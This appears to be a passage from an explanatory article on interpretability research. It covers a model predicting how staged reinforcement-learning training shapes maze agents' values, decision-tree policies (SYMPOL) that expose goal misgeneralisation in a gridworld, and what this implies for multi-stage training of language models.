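3. Calculate the probability that the agent reaches the goal, p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching nothing, which has a value of 0. If there is a distractor, its exponential joins the denominator.
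4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps that increase the objective J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).
5. Start the next stage from the w that the previous one produced.
6. For a test with objects A and B, predict choices of A, B and neither in proportion to exp(v_A), exp(v_B) and 1.

The first term of J is the agent's success rate. The second is an entropy bonus, which favours uncertain outcomes. Without the bonus, raising v would always increase J, so v would grow without limit. With the bonus and no distractor, v stops growing at 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so after training the simulated agent reaches its training goal about 81% of the time.

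For a stage without a distractor, each gradient step is

change in w = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × Sᵀφ

The first two factors are single numbers, so w always moves in the direction Sᵀφ. The goal's features share the credit for its success, with more salient features getting more.

The matrix S, the starting value w₀ and τ contain 57 adjustable numbers in total. Brown and Young fitted them to the agents' test choices and used the same 57 values for every agent. Simulated agents differ only in the list of goals and distractors they trained on.

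### A red ring and a black cross

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross and then has to choose between a red ring and a black cross. Only the features red and cross matter, because the agent has not trained on rings or on black. Red has a saliency of 1 and cross has a saliency of 2, with no feature confusion. Both latent variables start at 0, and τ is 0.5, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 2.

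At the start v is 0 and p is 0.5, so the first step changes the latent variables by 0.25 × (1, 2), to 0.25 for red and 0.5 for cross. Multiplying by the saliencies gives values of 0.25 for red and 1 for cross, so the red cross is now worth 1.25. The steps continue in the same direction until it is worth 2, with red contributing 0.4 and cross 1.6. These contributions are in the ratio 1 to 4, although the saliencies are 1 to 2, because saliency affects both how fast a latent variable grows and how much it contributes to the value.

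In the test, the red ring is worth 0.4 and the black cross 1.6. The agent should choose the black cross 67% of the time, the red ring 20%, and neither 13%.

Training could also include a stage with a red diamond, where diamonds have a saliency of 1. If this stage comes first, red and diamond each end up with a value of 1. When the red cross replaces the diamond, red already supplies half of the required 2, so the second stage only has to add 1, with 0.2 going to red and 0.8 to cross.

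| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Chooses red ring | Chooses black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 20% | 67% |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 51% | 34% |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 36% | 53% |

The first two agents finish training on the same goal and both value it at 2, so a designer who looked only at their final training scores would see no difference. In the test, though, one usually goes for the cross and the other more often goes for the ring. The example also reproduces how early values persist, new ones are suppressed and order matters. In this simplified version, order would not matter if the goals shared no features.

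The prediction for the agent trained only on a red cross is similar with Brown and Young's fitted numbers, which include feature confusion and a slightly negative starting value. It is 62% for the black cross, 8% for the red ring and 30% for neither if the simulated training runs to completion.

### How good the predictions are

Brown and Young measured error as the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted choices. They compared the full method with simpler versions and with a guess that gives the three outcomes equal probability. In the table below, lower errors are better. The first column of results is for training histories held out at random. For the other two, they fitted the method to one kind of history and tested it on another.

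| Method | Held-out histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No feature confusion | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The second test gave the most impressive result. The method had no examples of how a second stage changes an agent, yet it did much better than the version that ignored the first stage.

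Order mattered less than the examples of suppression might suggest. Ignoring order increased the error on held-out histories only slightly, though Brown and Young acknowledge that their method may not fully capture the effect of order.

Some of the remaining error is unavoidable for any method that gives each object a single value. When Brown and Young fitted a separate score for every object to each agent's own choices, the error was still 0.092, compared with 0.151 for their method on the same data.

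It predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties, compared with 77.28% for the version that used only the last stage. These figures come from the data used for fitting. Counting only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects lowers the accuracy to 79.03%. This is probably the fairer figure to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, which also describe choices between two objects.

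The tests held out training histories but not objects. Green objects and circles were new to the agents, but the method had already been fitted to other agents' choices among them. A designer who has never thought of lava has no such choices to fit and no entry for lava in the matrix.

### Reading the rules of a policy

All these predictions concern networks whose reasoning nobody can read directly. If the policy is instead a short list of rules, a designer can look for the wrong goal before running any test. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained such policies in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, and Marton (2026) presents the same case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*.

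The agents' policies are decision trees. Each node is a yes-or-no question about one feature, such as whether there is lava directly ahead, and the answers lead to an action. Standard RL algorithms improve a policy through many small adjustments. Trees are hard to train this way because a small change to a yes-or-no question usually changes none of the answers.

A common way around this is to train a neural network and then fit a tree to its behaviour. But the tree may behave differently from the network, in which case its rules explain little about the network's policy. On a pendulum-balancing task, for example, a network scored −191, while trees fitted to networks scored −854 or worse.

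SYMPOL, Marton and colleagues' method, trains the tree itself with PPO. The tree applies hard yes-or-no tests when it acts, but the algorithm treats them as smooth functions when it calculates how to adjust them. A neural network serves as the critic during training, but only the tree chooses actions, so a person can read the exact rules the agent follows. SYMPOL scored −323 on the pendulum, worse than the network but much better than the fitted trees.

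The case study uses DistShift, a small gridworld in which the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The tree consistently reached the goal, with an average reward of 0.939 compared with 0.951 for a neural network. Its rules amounted to not stepping into lava and keeping an empty square on the agent's left, which made the agent follow the wall. They included no instructions for getting around lava or looking for the goal.

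Marton and colleagues concluded from the tree's rules that the agent had not learned the task. They then tested it in grids where the goal and the lava had moved, and it got stuck. Neural networks failed in the same way, but a designer could not have predicted this from their training scores. A new tree trained on randomised grids had rules for avoiding lava and walls and for walking into the goal, and it solved those grids.

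Marton and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation, but because the agent got stuck, it looks more like a habit that stopped working. The warning is valuable either way to a designer who wants to know whether the policy is safe to use.

This is a single example from an environment built to test for this failure, so the researchers knew what to look for. The agent also received labels such as "lava" and "wall". A tree that split on individual pixels would be much harder to read. Even with good labels, small trees can perform worse than neural networks. In a simulated moon landing, Marton reports a score of −57 for the tree and 241 for a neural network.

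### From mazes to systems trained in several stages

Brown and Young eventually want to understand how training in stages shapes the values of the most capable AI systems. A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it on human preferences and often on reasoning problems. Their maze experiments show that good performance in the last stage can hide what an agent learned in an earlier one. The experiments also suggest checking whether a late stage in larger systems rewards behaviour the model already produces for another reason. If so, that stage may strengthen the old reason instead of teaching the intended one.

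The maze experiments do not measure how strong these effects are in a language model. Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages. They trained each agent with a single random seed, although they argue that the many similar combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for this. They also cite research in which much longer training overcame a network's early reliance on easy features, so early values and salient features might matter less in agents trained for longer.

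Brown and Young assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. This suits objects that consist of a colour and a shape, but an agent might value a red cross without valuing red things or crosses in general. When they added interactions between features, the method predicted less well in these mazes. They acknowledge that other tasks may need a more complicated rule.

A language model's situations also don't come with a list of ten features, so somebody would have to choose the features. They would then have to collect the choices of many models with different training histories and fit the saliency matrix to those choices. It is feasible to train hundreds of small maze agents for this purpose, but not hundreds of large language models, so the matrix would have to be fitted to smaller models. Nobody has tested whether this matrix would also describe a large one.
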